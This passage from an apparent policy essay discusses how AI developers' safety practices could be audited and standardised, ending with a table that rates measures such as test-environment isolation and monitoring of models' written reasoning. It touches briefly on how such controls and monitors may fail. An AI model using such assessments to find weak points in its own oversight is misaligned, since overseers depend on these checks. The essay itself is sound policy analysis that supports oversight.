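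The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomes this flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to have "robust" controls if nobody has defined the word. One auditor might check that the company has a written policy on test environments, while another might try to break out of the environment itself. Both could report that the controls are robust, and a company could choose the auditor with the easier check.

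Even without a common standard, auditors could check whether each developer follows its own framework. This would catch a company that ignored its promises. But it would also reward developers for promising very little, because a company that promised no outside tests would pass and one that completed nine of the ten it promised would fail.

Auditors will more likely combine the developers' own policies with provisional documents such as the October practices and the EU code. The UK's AI Security Institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, but the British prime minister promised in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. Governments need a short, dated set of requirements that auditors can apply and that someone has a duty to revise, but they don't have to finish a formal standard by 2028.

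Such a set could include the four stronger practices and the minimum contents of a safety framework. The table gives a verdict on each practice as of December 2026.

| Practice | Does it work? | How soon will it change? | Loss while developers differ | Speed of correction | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Probably, if companies report honestly | Slowly, apart from severity scales | Large | Fast | Standardise definitions and deadlines now | Fairly high |
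| Baseline security | Yes against common attacks, less clear against capable agents | Slowly | Large | Moderate | Standardise now and accept equivalent methods | Fairly high |
| Reporting of evaluation methods | Yes, for comparing results | Slowly | Large | Fast | Standardise now | High |
| Isolation of test environments | Partly | Goals slowly, barriers quickly | Large, mostly for outsiders | Moderate | Standardise goals, checks and records, and specify barriers separately | Moderate |
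| Capability evaluations | Varies by test | Often within two years | Moderate | Too slow for individual tests | Require testing but don't fix the tests | Fairly high |
| Compute thresholds | Only as a rough filter | Within a few years | Moderate | Moderate | Use to select models for closer examination | Moderate |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Sometimes | Unknown, possibly soon | Possibly large | Slow once developers redesign their models | Agree on a measurement first | Low |
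| Safety frameworks | Not yet tested | Within a year or two | Large if competitors weaken theirs | Fast for a company, slower for a common floor | Set minimum contents but not thresholds | Moderate |
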